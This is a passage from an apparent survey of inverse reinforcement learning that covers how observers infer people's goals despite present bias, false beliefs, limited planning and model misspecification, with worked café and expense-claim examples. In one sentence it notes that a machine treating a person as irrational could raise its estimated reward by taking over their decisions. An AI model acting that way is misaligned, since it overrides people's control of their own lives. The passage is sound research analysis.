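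*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn from experience. An agent that misperceives its rewards can leave exactly the same record as an unbiased agent in a different environment. For example, if a café makes good coffee 80 per cent of the time and a customer fails to appreciate a quarter of the good cups, she judges 60 per cent of the cups to be good. An unbiased customer would do the same at a café where 60 per cent of the cups are good. If both learn in the same way, they will make the same choices equally often, however long the record runs.

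McGinn rejects charity as the extra assumption. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, he argues that if interpreters had to treat people as mostly right, sceptical worries about whether we know anything of the outside world or of other minds wouldn't arise. He finds that result absurd.

Lewis later relied on a different restriction, which Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs from Lewis's papers and letters. The beliefs and desires an interpreter assigns must first fit what the person does in response to evidence. Lewis expected many assignments to pass this test, so he added "principles of humanity", which favour beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. In his words, "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". He also ruled out artificial desires, such as wanting to live for an even number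 of weeks if one was born on a Monday, and wanting a long life otherwise.

These restrictions seem to exclude all three degenerate pairs. Wanting to do whatever one is about to do is at least as artificial as the Monday desire. A woman who wants nothing, or who always chooses what she likes least, doesn't meet Lewis's other requirement, that people act more or less sensibly given what they want. He required only "near-enough" rationality, so his view allows for ordinary mistakes.

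Lewis's principles don't help much with the original puzzle, though, because someone could just as reasonably prefer the far café as fail to notice the near one. He only sketched the principles, and a full version would have to specify how likely each kind of mistake is.

### Why people manage anyway

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Anyone who sees a man running after a departing bus will conclude that he wanted to catch it, not that he enjoys running behind buses. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, cover which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

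This agreement shows that a brain can hold suitable assumptions. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions are correct, since people who agree may share the same blind spots. It also doesn't show how to write the assumptions down. Recognising a face feels easy too, but programmers spent decades trying to get computers to do it.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case in which researchers give a program a few labelled examples, such as that anchoring is a bias and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. Once the program has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn much more from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. In the gloomy case, the program lacks that rough idea and might treat all this writing as more behaviour to predict, much as a listener might treat a speech by a dishonest politician.

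In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too mixed up in the brain for a few examples to separate them. Someone might offer more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number, or when the bottle has a beautiful label. Most people would call the first a bias and the second a matter of taste, but in both cases something other than the wine has changed the offer. A program that learned the distinction from clear examples could easily get cases like these wrong. Armstrong also considers having the program copy the part of the brain that interprets other people, but finding that part may require the understanding the program lacks.

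Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also notes that enough data and an accurate model of how someone decides would, in principle, reveal their biases.

### Asking people and looking inside them

An observer could ask the woman which café she prefers. In theory, her answer is just more behaviour, and the greedy pair explains it as easily as it explains her walk, by giving her a reward of 1 for saying it. But the answer is very useful to an observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable for questions about coffee, but less so for questions such as how much someone cares about the poor.

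In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The man who filed his expense claim on the last day might well approve of filing on the first. If the same preferences produce both his action and his approval, bias must explain the difference. The observer still has to decide which of the two is biased, because people sometimes approve of things only to look good.

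Evidence from inside the brain could help tell a preference from a mistake when behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Her cards suggest that she will win, but Bob's confidence suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. If she stays in, she may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. Both explanations fit her choice, though their reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

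But this works only if the labels in the code are accurate, and a brain has no labels. Even a full understanding of a mechanism may not show what it prefers. Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different one. The switch might force the machine to act against its preferences, free it to act on them, or change what it prefers. All three descriptions are consistent with everything there is to know about how the machine works.

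Brain evidence would still help with some questions about people. If fear always stops a man from acting on a wish, or even mentioning it, the wish will never show in his behaviour but might show in his brain. A scan might also reveal whether the woman recognises the small sign for the upstairs café.

### Choices people would make with more time

Another approach is to give people more information and more time to think, see how their choices change, and extrapolate. The observer doesn't have to list every human mistake, because people correct many of their own. If the woman switches to the near café after trying both for a month, her new choice is better evidence of her taste than her old routine was.

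This approach assumes that the changes are improvements. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of heroin. Someone who tried it would probably enjoy it and want more, and would know something about it that others don't, so an observer could conclude that everyone who avoids heroin is making a mistake. Nearly everyone would say that the drug has damaged the user's judgement, but that is another normative assumption. The order in which people hear arguments might also affect what they end up preferring.

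Mistaken assumptions of this kind are dangerous in a powerful machine. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a machine models a person as not fully rational, it can often score higher on its own estimate of the person's rewards by taking over their decisions. Their framework accounts for the person's wish to run their own life only if the observer includes that wish in the reward function.

### Whether there is anything to find

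All of these approaches assume that the person has a reward function to discover. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* questions this assumption by describing a robot that scans its surroundings and fires a laser at anything blue. The robot seems to want less blue in the world, but when someone projects a blue hologram, it keeps firing at the hologram and ignores the grey projector. If someone puts a colour-reversing lens on its camera, it fires at yellow things and does nothing about the lens. The essay concludes that the robot is only carrying out its program and has no goal.

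People may be partly like this. If nature didn't build them out of a planner and a reward function, no way of splitting their behaviour into the two is the true one, although some may be more useful than others. Commenters on the essay noticed an important difference between people and the robot, which is that people care about what they want and can say that they aren't sure or would like to think about it first.

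Davidson accepted that there may be no fact about which of several good interpretations is correct. He compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That is reassuring if the interpretations differ only in how they describe the same thing, since a thermostat can keep a room equally warm on either scale. But if an interpretation reverses someone's reward function, a machine that acts on it will do the opposite of what they want.

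Lewis thought that any serious indeterminacy would show that philosophers hadn't yet found all the principles of interpretation. He did allow that some indeterminacy lies in the person being interpreted, as when a compulsive thief has confused desires. There may be no settled answer to whether the thief wants to steal, and a machine that assigned him a single reward function and acted on it would be deciding the question for him.

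## Modelling people who plan badly, know little or change their minds

An observer can't separate goals from mistakes without assuming something about the mistakes. In the noisily rational model, mistakes are random, but many human limits lead a person to make the same mistake repeatedly. Researchers have modelled several such limits, and each model changes what a given behaviour implies about the person's goals.

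### Present bias

Suppose an observer watches the man with the expense claim and wants to work out R, the value he places on the reimbursement. The observer knows that he values filing at −6 and that R falls by 0.5 with each day of delay, but not that R is 14.

An observer who assumes the man has no present bias expects him to file a worthwhile claim immediately, because delay only shrinks the payment. So when he waits on day 1, the observer concludes that R − 6 is at most 0, so R is at most 6. On day 3 he files, which requires R − 1 − 6 to be at least 0, so R must be at least 7. No value of R fits both days, so the observer has to treat some of his choices as mistakes.

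Now suppose the observer allows for a present bias b. The man waits on the first two days if b is below about 0.92. He files on day 3 if b × (R − 1) is at least 6, so R must be at least 1 + 6/b.

| Present bias b | What filing on day 3 implies about R |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | At least 7.7 |
| 0.75 | At least 9 |
| 0.5 | At least 13 |
| 0.3 | At least 21 |

The true value is now among the possible answers, but his behaviour gives only a lower limit, and that limit depends on b.

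Steinhardt and Evans simulated a longer case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and an observer estimates after each day how much finishing is worth to her. The observer's first model assumes that she plans perfectly apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days, the observer using this model was almost certain that finishing was worth less than 1 to her. When she finished on day 9, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started. The observer could fit the model to the whole record only by treating her behaviour as very random, and random behaviour reveals little about what someone wants.

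The second model allowed that she might discount the future hyperbolically. Under this model, the observer never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

Hyperbolic discounting resembles present bias, but the weight on a reward falls smoothly with delay. A reward d steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and one step per day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). A person who discounts this way will prefer to wait for the $110 when both dates are far off, then change her mind as they approach.

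She may or may not see this coming. A naive planner expects to keep her present ranking of the options, while a sophisticated one knows that it will change. In the model that Evans and colleagues use, both value an action as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the undiscounted reward and a′ is the next action. The naive planner predicts a′ with delay d + 1, as if she will still be viewing it from a distance when she chooses it. The sophisticated planner predicts a′ with delay 0, the delay she will actually face then.

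This explains why the walker on the doughnut map gave in to temptation. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop near the end. She could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and she would have kept walking if she had wanted the café throughout.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her, and walking itself costs nothing. At the start, the closer branch is 4 steps away and the café is 7. At the door of the second branch, the café is 2 steps away. If the café is worth V, her walk requires

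V/(1 + 7k) > 6/(1 + 4k) and V/(1 + 2k) < 6

| Impatience k | Values of the café that fit her walk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.5 | 9 to 12 |
| 1 | 9.6 to 18 |
| 2 | 10 to 30 |

One walk is therefore evidence about both her impatience and her tastes. She must be fairly impatient and must prefer the café, though not by too much. Evans and colleagues infer both at once, along with her beliefs and how noisy her choices are, by giving every combination a probability and updating these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

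A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Taking extra trouble to remove a tempting option is a good sign of present bias, because someone without that bias has no reason to do so.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgements. In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker go straight to the café twice, then rated explanations of either the tempted walk or the detour. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker gave in to temptation on the tempted walk and avoided it by taking the detour. In another experiment, 50 people saw two trips that ended at the doughnut shop and one that reached the café by the detour. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, and the model gave that preference a probability of 0.59. A model without time inconsistency gave a higher probability to the walker preferring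 the doughnuts.

The match between 54 per cent and 0.59 is weak evidence. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and a share of people is a different kind of quantity from one observer's probability. The result suggests that many people look beyond the number of visits, but it can't show that they were right, because the walker was a figure on a map.

### False or missing beliefs

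The standard model allows for false beliefs by giving the person a probability for each possible state of the world, s. After observing o, they update these probabilities using P(s | o) ∝ P(s) × P(o | s), then choose the action with the highest average value under them. Someone who suddenly changes course after learning something, such as by turning round at a locked door, may have held a false belief.

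Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour, just as different combinations of impatience and preferences can. In a variant of the detour, the longer route also passes a noodle shop that has closed. Taking this route suggests that the walker likes noodles a lot if she was fairly sure the shop was open, but it is no evidence of whether she likes them if she knew it was closed. People who knew nothing about the walker explained such walks by false beliefs or simple preferences more often than by temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, since temptation explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a limited range.

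Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Forgetting is harder to model, because people forget some strings of characters and not others. An observer who doesn't account for forgetting might conclude that a man who keeps resetting his password does so because he wants to.

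Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that professional players want to win and looked for false beliefs among them. They studied how often players serve to the left, to the right or at the receiver's body. A server should vary the direction to stay unpredictable. If he does this optimally, he wins equally often with each direction, since otherwise he should use the better one more. Most of the elite players they tested won more often with some directions than with others.

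Anderson and colleagues then fitted three models with different planning horizons to ten pairings of server and receiver. The models assume that the server is trying to win with the current serve, to win the current point (allowing for a second serve), or to win the whole game. Fitting each model gives the beliefs about each direction's chances that would best explain the server's choices. The current-point model fitted best in four pairings, the current-serve model in three and the whole-game model in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description did better than all three.

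Players would have gained a lot from accurate beliefs, but almost nothing from planning further ahead with the beliefs from the current-point model. With accurate beliefs and full planning, Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would have risen from 71 to 91.5 per cent, if Djokovic didn't adapt. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is inaccurate beliefs, not an inability to optimise.

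However, these are simply the beliefs that make the serves look sensible, so they would absorb any other reason for serving that way. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, made the opposite assumption. Using data from the same online project, Dupuy studied how much risk players take on their serves and assumed that they maximise perfectly but may enjoy winning a rally:

utility = P(win the point) + w × P(win it in a rally)

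The estimated weight w was positive for 119 of 151 players and statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this preference for rallies, players would serve more riskily and win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points, which would add about $33,000 to a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

Dupuy cites as independent evidence players' remarks about enjoyment and the roughly 90 per cent of training time that top players spend on rallies from the back of the court. But they may spend that time on rallies because they find them harder to master. Cautious serving would also suit a player who dreads double faults, or one who underestimates how often a riskier serve goes in. The two studies cover different decisions, so both could be right. But an observer who saw only the serves could not tell a false belief from an unusual taste without ruling one out in advance.

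A person's uncertainty can sometimes help an observer learn their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves this for yes-or-no decisions in which the person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a doctor treats patients who have a 20 per cent chance of a disease but not those with a 10 per cent chance. She must consider a missed case between 4 and 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If she always knew who was ill, she would never have to make that trade-off, and nobody could learn it from her decisions.

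### Short horizons and small planning budgets

The simplest model of a short-sighted person counts only the rewards in the next n steps:

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′), with Q₀ = 0

A woman who looks only two blocks ahead will choose a nearby café over one three blocks further on, even if the far one is worth ten times as much to her. An observer who assumes that she looks further ahead will conclude that she prefers the near one. The observer can tell a short horizon from impatience by checking how she responds to very large distant rewards. A big enough reward will sway an impatient person, but not someone who doesn't look far enough ahead to see it.

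This model works badly when the early steps earn nothing. In a puzzle where gems lie behind locked doors, someone who looks five moves ahead may see no reward, and the model can't explain why they pick up a key. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits how much a person searches, not how far ahead rewards count. Its simulated planner explores positions where the number of moves so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance is small. When its search budget runs out, it carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again. The budget varies at random and averages 38 positions with the paper's main settings.

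To infer a goal, the observer starts with a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, the observer extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move, and replaces the poor ones. This saves a lot of computation because the observer doesn't have to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance. In the gem puzzle, this method took an average of 0.86 seconds per move, while a standard version of Bayesian IRL took 154 seconds and did no better than chance.

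The method can learn from plans that fail. In a pilot study, 8 people watched ten recordings, six of which contained detours or failures, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their judgements correlated more closely with the method's (0.89) than with those of Bayesian IRL (0.51). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the method on the moves of five real people. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time with three possible gems, and 73 per cent of the time in a block-stacking puzzle with five possible words.

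*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two other kinds of mistake. At each step the agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, or make a move it didn't intend. In one recording, the agent uses its key on the first door in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and can then no longer reach the gem. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened, and the new model gave the same answer. Under the noisily rational model, the red gem became less likely at that moment, because a planner who sees the whole puzzle would hardly ever make its goal unreachable.

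Something similar happened when an agent stacked blocks to spell "paer". People took it for a misspelt "pear", while the noisily rational model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away. Overall, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 in the gem puzzle and 0.86 in the word puzzle.

The noisily rational model did well on short-sighted plans in the word puzzle, though, because the agent could undo them in one or two moves, and random slips explain mistakes that small. A model of planning is more useful when someone walks a long way back for a key or fails. Alanqary and colleagues designed the recordings to contain particular mistakes and fitted every model's settings to the human answers, so their experiments are better evidence of how people interpret others than of how people plan.

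### Costly attention

Someone may choose badly because checking the facts isn't worth the trouble. In models of rational inattention, a person first decides how closely to look and then acts on what they notice. They choose the way of looking, α, that maximises

E[value of the best action, given what they notice] − C(α)

where C is the cost of looking. In the most common version, C is λ times the amount of information gained. In full, the formula that Matějka and McKay derived for the person's choices is

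P(a | x) = P(a) exp(u(x, a)/λ) / Σ P(a′) exp(u(x, a′)/λ)

This is the noisily rational formula with an extra term, P(a), which is how often the person takes action a overall. The extra term makes habitual actions more likely.

Suppose the woman faces two cafés whose quality varies from day to day, and going to the better one is worth 2 more to her. With λ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| How often the far café is the better one | How often she goes there on those days |
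|---|---|
| 50% of days | 88% |
| 20% of days | 47% |
| 10% of days | Never |

In the last row, she does best by always going to the near café without checking. A noisily rational person with β = 1 would go to the far café on 88 per cent of its good days in every row. So one sign of inattention is missing rare opportunities much more often than common ones of equal value.

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, looked for this kind of behaviour in data on 140,000 videos. They treated each group of about 3,500 viewers as one person who makes some effort to find out how popular a video is, then comments on it and rates it. A group passed their test if no other response would have suited it better, given what it seems to have noticed, and if it couldn't have gained by swapping the attention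 it gave in different situations. Most groups passed, and the fitted utilities suggest that people prefer to comment on videos that seem popular.

Passing the test shows that some combination of tastes and attention costs fits the recorded behaviour. As with the budget tests, a pass is stronger evidence if random behaviour would have failed. The pooled behaviour of thousands of viewers also needn't resemble that of any one viewer.

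### People who are still learning

All the models so far give the person fixed habits of thought. But someone who has just moved to a city may not yet know which café they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues examine what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one. The observer can look for choices that vary at first and settle down with experience.

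They consider two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may use any method as long as the average loss shrinks towards zero:

Σ [R(best option) − R(option chosen at time t)] ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T → 0

T is the number of choices. The second kind is noisily rational but relies on estimates of each option's value, which approach the true values over time.

| What the observer wants to infer | No-regret learner | Noisily rational learner |
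|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Open |
| How strongly a noisily rational person would favour each option | Impossible | Open |
| What every option is worth | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The observer of the no-regret learner can predict that the last option chosen is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner loses 100 in total over 10,000 choices, the observer's predictions lose at most 101. The proof of the impossibility results is equally short. Someone who goes to the same café every day has no regret whether they like it far more than the others or like all the cafés equally, so the observer can't tell which is true, however many more visits they see.

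The noisily rational learner sometimes picks worse options, and an observer can estimate each option's value from how often they pick it. The observer takes the logarithm of each option's share of the choices, subtracts the average logarithm and divides by β. If someone picks three cafés 60, 30 and 10 times in 100 days and β is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, relative to the average café. Early, ill-informed choices distort these estimates, but less and less as the record grows. The proof requires the observer to know β, and its guarantee weakens if the person rarely tries some of the options. The open entries in the table are guarantees that have been conjectured but not proved.

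### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn the planner instead of picking a bias from a list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. They first trained the network to act like the person, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards until it reproduced the behaviour they wanted to explain.

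Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so they had to add assumptions. They always assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn the person's biases from those tasks. The second was that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts as a copy of a perfect planner and then changes to fit the person's behaviour.

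They tested both on twelve simulated walkers in small mazes. Some were naive or sophisticated about temptation, some were short-sighted, and some were over- or underconfident that their moves would work. Half also made random slips. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. The last two columns cover the naive walker without random slips.

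| Observer's model | Average score, all walkers | Score, naive walker | Naive walker's moves predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Network, biases learned where goals are known | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Network, biases learned from a near-optimal start | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Network, biases learned with no such start | 3% | 3% | 71% |
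| Exact planner, no bias | 72% | 96% | 25% |

Among the networks, learning the biases usually worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But a network only approximates planning, which lowered the scores. For a walker with no biases, an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the gain from learning. That holds for the walkers without random slips, but for two of the walkers with slips, the exact planner's score fell to about 9 per cent, while the learned planners scored between 79 and 91.

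The exact planner probably did so well on the naive walker because the walker usually ends up at the best square, and an observer who identifies that square can collect most of the reward without understanding how the walker got there. In real tasks, the goal is less likely to be so obvious. People may also plan differently in different kinds of task, which would undermine the assumption behind both methods.

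The fifth row shows why it is risky to choose a model by its predictions. With no assumption that the walker was close to optimal, the network predicted the walker's moves better than any other model in the table but learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted.

In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah said he had come to see the noisily rational model as a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. But he added that it treats a systematic mistake as a preference. Filan suggested creating tasks with known goals by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so someone who maximises expected utility values them twice as much as one, whatever that person thinks about money.

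### When added detail helps

A more detailed model of the person helps most when a mistake is systematic and the observer can see situations where the mistake and the preference would lead to different actions. Otherwise it mostly adds possible explanations for the same behaviour. The man who filed on day 3 could have had several reasons, and each leads to a different conclusion about R.

| Why he waited | What filing on day 3 implies about R |
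|---|---|
| Present bias of 0.5 | At least 13 |
| He expected filing to be easier the next day | At least 7 |
| He forgot until day 3 | At least 7 |
| He only learned on day 3 that the company pays such claims | At least 7 |

One late claim isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. If he forgot, a reminder on day 1 should make him file at once, but it wouldn't help if he delayed because of present bias. If he expected an easier day, he should stop waiting after enough days turn out to be no easier.

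If reminders and experience don't help, present bias is the likely cause, and the observer could estimate b from claims where R is known. If the man files at the last minute when R is 14 but never files when it is 12, his b must be between about 0.46 and 0.55. When he files another claim on day 3 and the observer doesn't know its value to him, the observer can conclude that R is at least 12. If his b were 0.9, R could be as low as 7.7. This assumes that his b is the same for every claim, but he might be much more patient about a claim for a holiday with friends than about one for a conference he hated.

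## Measuring the harm done by a wrong model of the person

Suppose the late filer is away, and a machine can pay someone 9 to file his claim on day 1. The claim is worth 14 to him, so the machine should pay. A cautious machine uses the lowest value of R that fits his past behaviour. If it assumes his present bias b is 0.5, that value is 13, and it pays the fee. If it assumes b is 0.9, the value is 7.7, so it lets the claim lapse and he loses 5. If the fee were 5, the same error would do him no harm, because the machine would still pay.

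Every model of a person is partly wrong. Researchers call a model misspecified when the process that produced the behaviour isn't among those the model allows. Since some misspecification is unavoidable, it helps to know how far the inferred reward function is from the true one and how much harm acting on it would do.

### When two reward functions are close enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions that turn rewards into policies. The person's behaviour comes from g, but the observer assumes f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R̂ for which

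f(R̂) = g(R)

where R is the true reward function. The inferred one reproduces the behaviour perfectly, even if it is badly wrong.

They use two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires R̂ and R to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose three cafés are worth 9, 6 and 2 to the woman, but she goes to the third more often than the second because it has a bright sign. A noisily rational model ranks the first café correctly but reverses the other two. That meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one, and a machine using this model will take her to the worst café if it can't get into the first.

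Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. These are multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a café is open three days in four, a reward of 8 for going there when it is open and 0 when it is shut has the same average as a reward of 6 either way.

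A model f is robust to g if every R̂ that satisfies the equation is close enough to R. Skalse and Abate also require that f give a close enough answer when f is the correct model, and that f can produce every policy g can.

| Observer's model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
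| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The noisily rational model does well by the weaker standard because it treats the most frequent action as the best one. Under maximum causal entropy, the most frequent action isn't always the best. Suppose the street on the left has one café worth 5.5 and the street on the right has two worth 5 each. The right street's soft value is 5.69, so the model predicts that most people will turn right, although the best café is on the left.

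A wrong β is harmless only while all the rewards come from the same inference. Suppose the far café is better for her by 2 and β is 1, but the machine assumes 0.5 and infers a difference of 4. It still ranks the cafés correctly. But if it then learns separately that taking a taxi to the far café would lower her reward by 3, it will book the taxi and leave her 1 worse off than at the near café.

All three models fail even the weaker standard if the discount factor or the account of how actions change states is wrong. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but they couldn't check this with their yes-or-no standards.

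### A distance between reward functions

They returned to this in 2024 with a measure of distance. Subtracting one list of rewards from another doesn't work well, because doubling every reward gives a very different list with the same ranking, while two lists of tiny rewards can be almost identical and rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a measure called STARC. It replaces each reward function with the smallest one that shaping and moving reward between outcomes can produce, scales the result to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two:

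d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the reward function after these steps. In a single choice between two cafés, finding the smallest version means subtracting the average. Values of 6 and 10 become −2 and 2, and scaling these to length 1 gives −0.71 and 0.71. Values of 60 and 61 become the same two numbers, so the distance between the pairs is 0. Values of 10 and 6 become 0.71 and −0.71, which is a distance of 1 from the other two pairs. Unrelated reward functions, whose standardised versions are at right angles to each other, are about 0.71 apart.

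This distance limits how much a machine can lose. Suppose the inferred reward function R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, so the machine switches from π₁ to π₂. By the true reward function R₁,

loss from switching ≤ U × (value of best policy − value of worst policy) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant. There is a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that some switch the machine would approve of really does cost a lot, relative to what is at stake.

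By this measure, a tiny error in the observed policy can make the inference badly wrong. If two cafés are worth 10.01 and 9.99 and β is 1, the woman goes to the first on 50.5 per cent of days, or 49.5 per cent if the values are swapped. An observer who is off by one percentage point can therefore get the ranking backwards, which is a distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem affects every model in which a small change in rewards produces a small change in behaviour.

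The woman would hardly notice this error, since the cafés differ by only 0.02. But the same percentages could come from someone with a β of 0.01 for whom the cafés differ by 2. Near-random choices may mean that little is at stake, or that a lot is at stake and the person is bad at choosing.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Skalse and Abate also prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. The proof covers any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, and any environment in which actions matter.

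Suppose the woman can stop at the near café, which the observer knows is worth 6 to her, or take a tram and have coffee one step later. The tram ride is worth −1, the coffee is worth 10 and her γ is 0.9, so taking the tram is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The observer works out the 8 from how often she takes the tram, but thinks that γ is 0.89. Any values m for the ride and y for the coffee will then fit, as long as

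m + 0.89y = 8

One solution is m = 453 and y = −500, which describes a woman who loves trams and hates coffee. If a machine plans with these rewards and the correct γ of 0.9, it calculates the tram's value as 453 − 450 = 3. It will stop at the near café, and she loses 2 units of reward.

With the correct γ, each solution gives the tram a value of 8 + 0.01y, which falls below 6 only if y is below −200. An observer who is sure that any coffee is worth between −20 and 20 to her would estimate the tram's value at between 7.8 and 8.2 and make the right choice. The theorem depends on huge rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

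A similar theorem covers mistakes about the environment. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery floor on which someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either diagonal. One reward function gives 1 wherever they land. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on a diagonal. Both average 1, so the person would behave the same way on the slippery floor under either. On a floor with good grip, a machine given the second reward function would avoid stepping right.

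### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, though they start with a bad case of their own. They measure the error in the model by how much its probabilities π̃ differ from the person's real ones π:

D = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π̃(a)]

D is 0 when the assumed model matches the person's behaviour. Suppose someone can turn a dial to any position between 0 and 1. An observer sees them choose 1 and concludes that they like high settings. But people who like low settings might also greatly overvalue a band of positions around 1. If the band is narrow enough, D is almost 0, yet the observer has inferred the opposite of the person's taste. Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this can make inference fail under any assumed model when actions are continuous. The quirk has to fall exactly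 on the recorded actions, though, so they think it unlikely in practice.

Their main theorem rules such quirks out. It assumes that only one reward function fits best, and that the fit gets worse at a minimum rate as the reward moves away from it. The second condition is called strong log-concavity, and a constant c measures the rate. If θ is the list of reward weights,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

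where D is averaged over the states the person visits. The reason is that the true reward can fit worse than the best-fitting one by at most D per choice, and the second condition means that rewards that fit almost equally well must be close together.

Suppose the far café is better by 2, so the noisily rational model predicts that the woman will go there on 88 per cent of days, but she goes on 85 per cent. The observer infers a difference of 1.73, an error of 0.27, and D is about 0.0042. If the observer knows that the difference lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the theorem's upper bound on the error is 0.28, close to the actual error. If the difference could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, c drops to 0.000045 and the bound rises to about 14. The bound becomes useless because someone who chooses the far café almost every time behaves much the same whether it is better by 9 or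 by 10.

The condition can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

Their experiments support the hopeful view. In three small mazes, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed they were noisily rational and inferred the goal's value from their behaviour. Small biases led to small errors in the inferred value, with no sudden jumps.

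Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these games, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation in different proportions. The larger the share of imitated human play, the more accurate the observer's answer.

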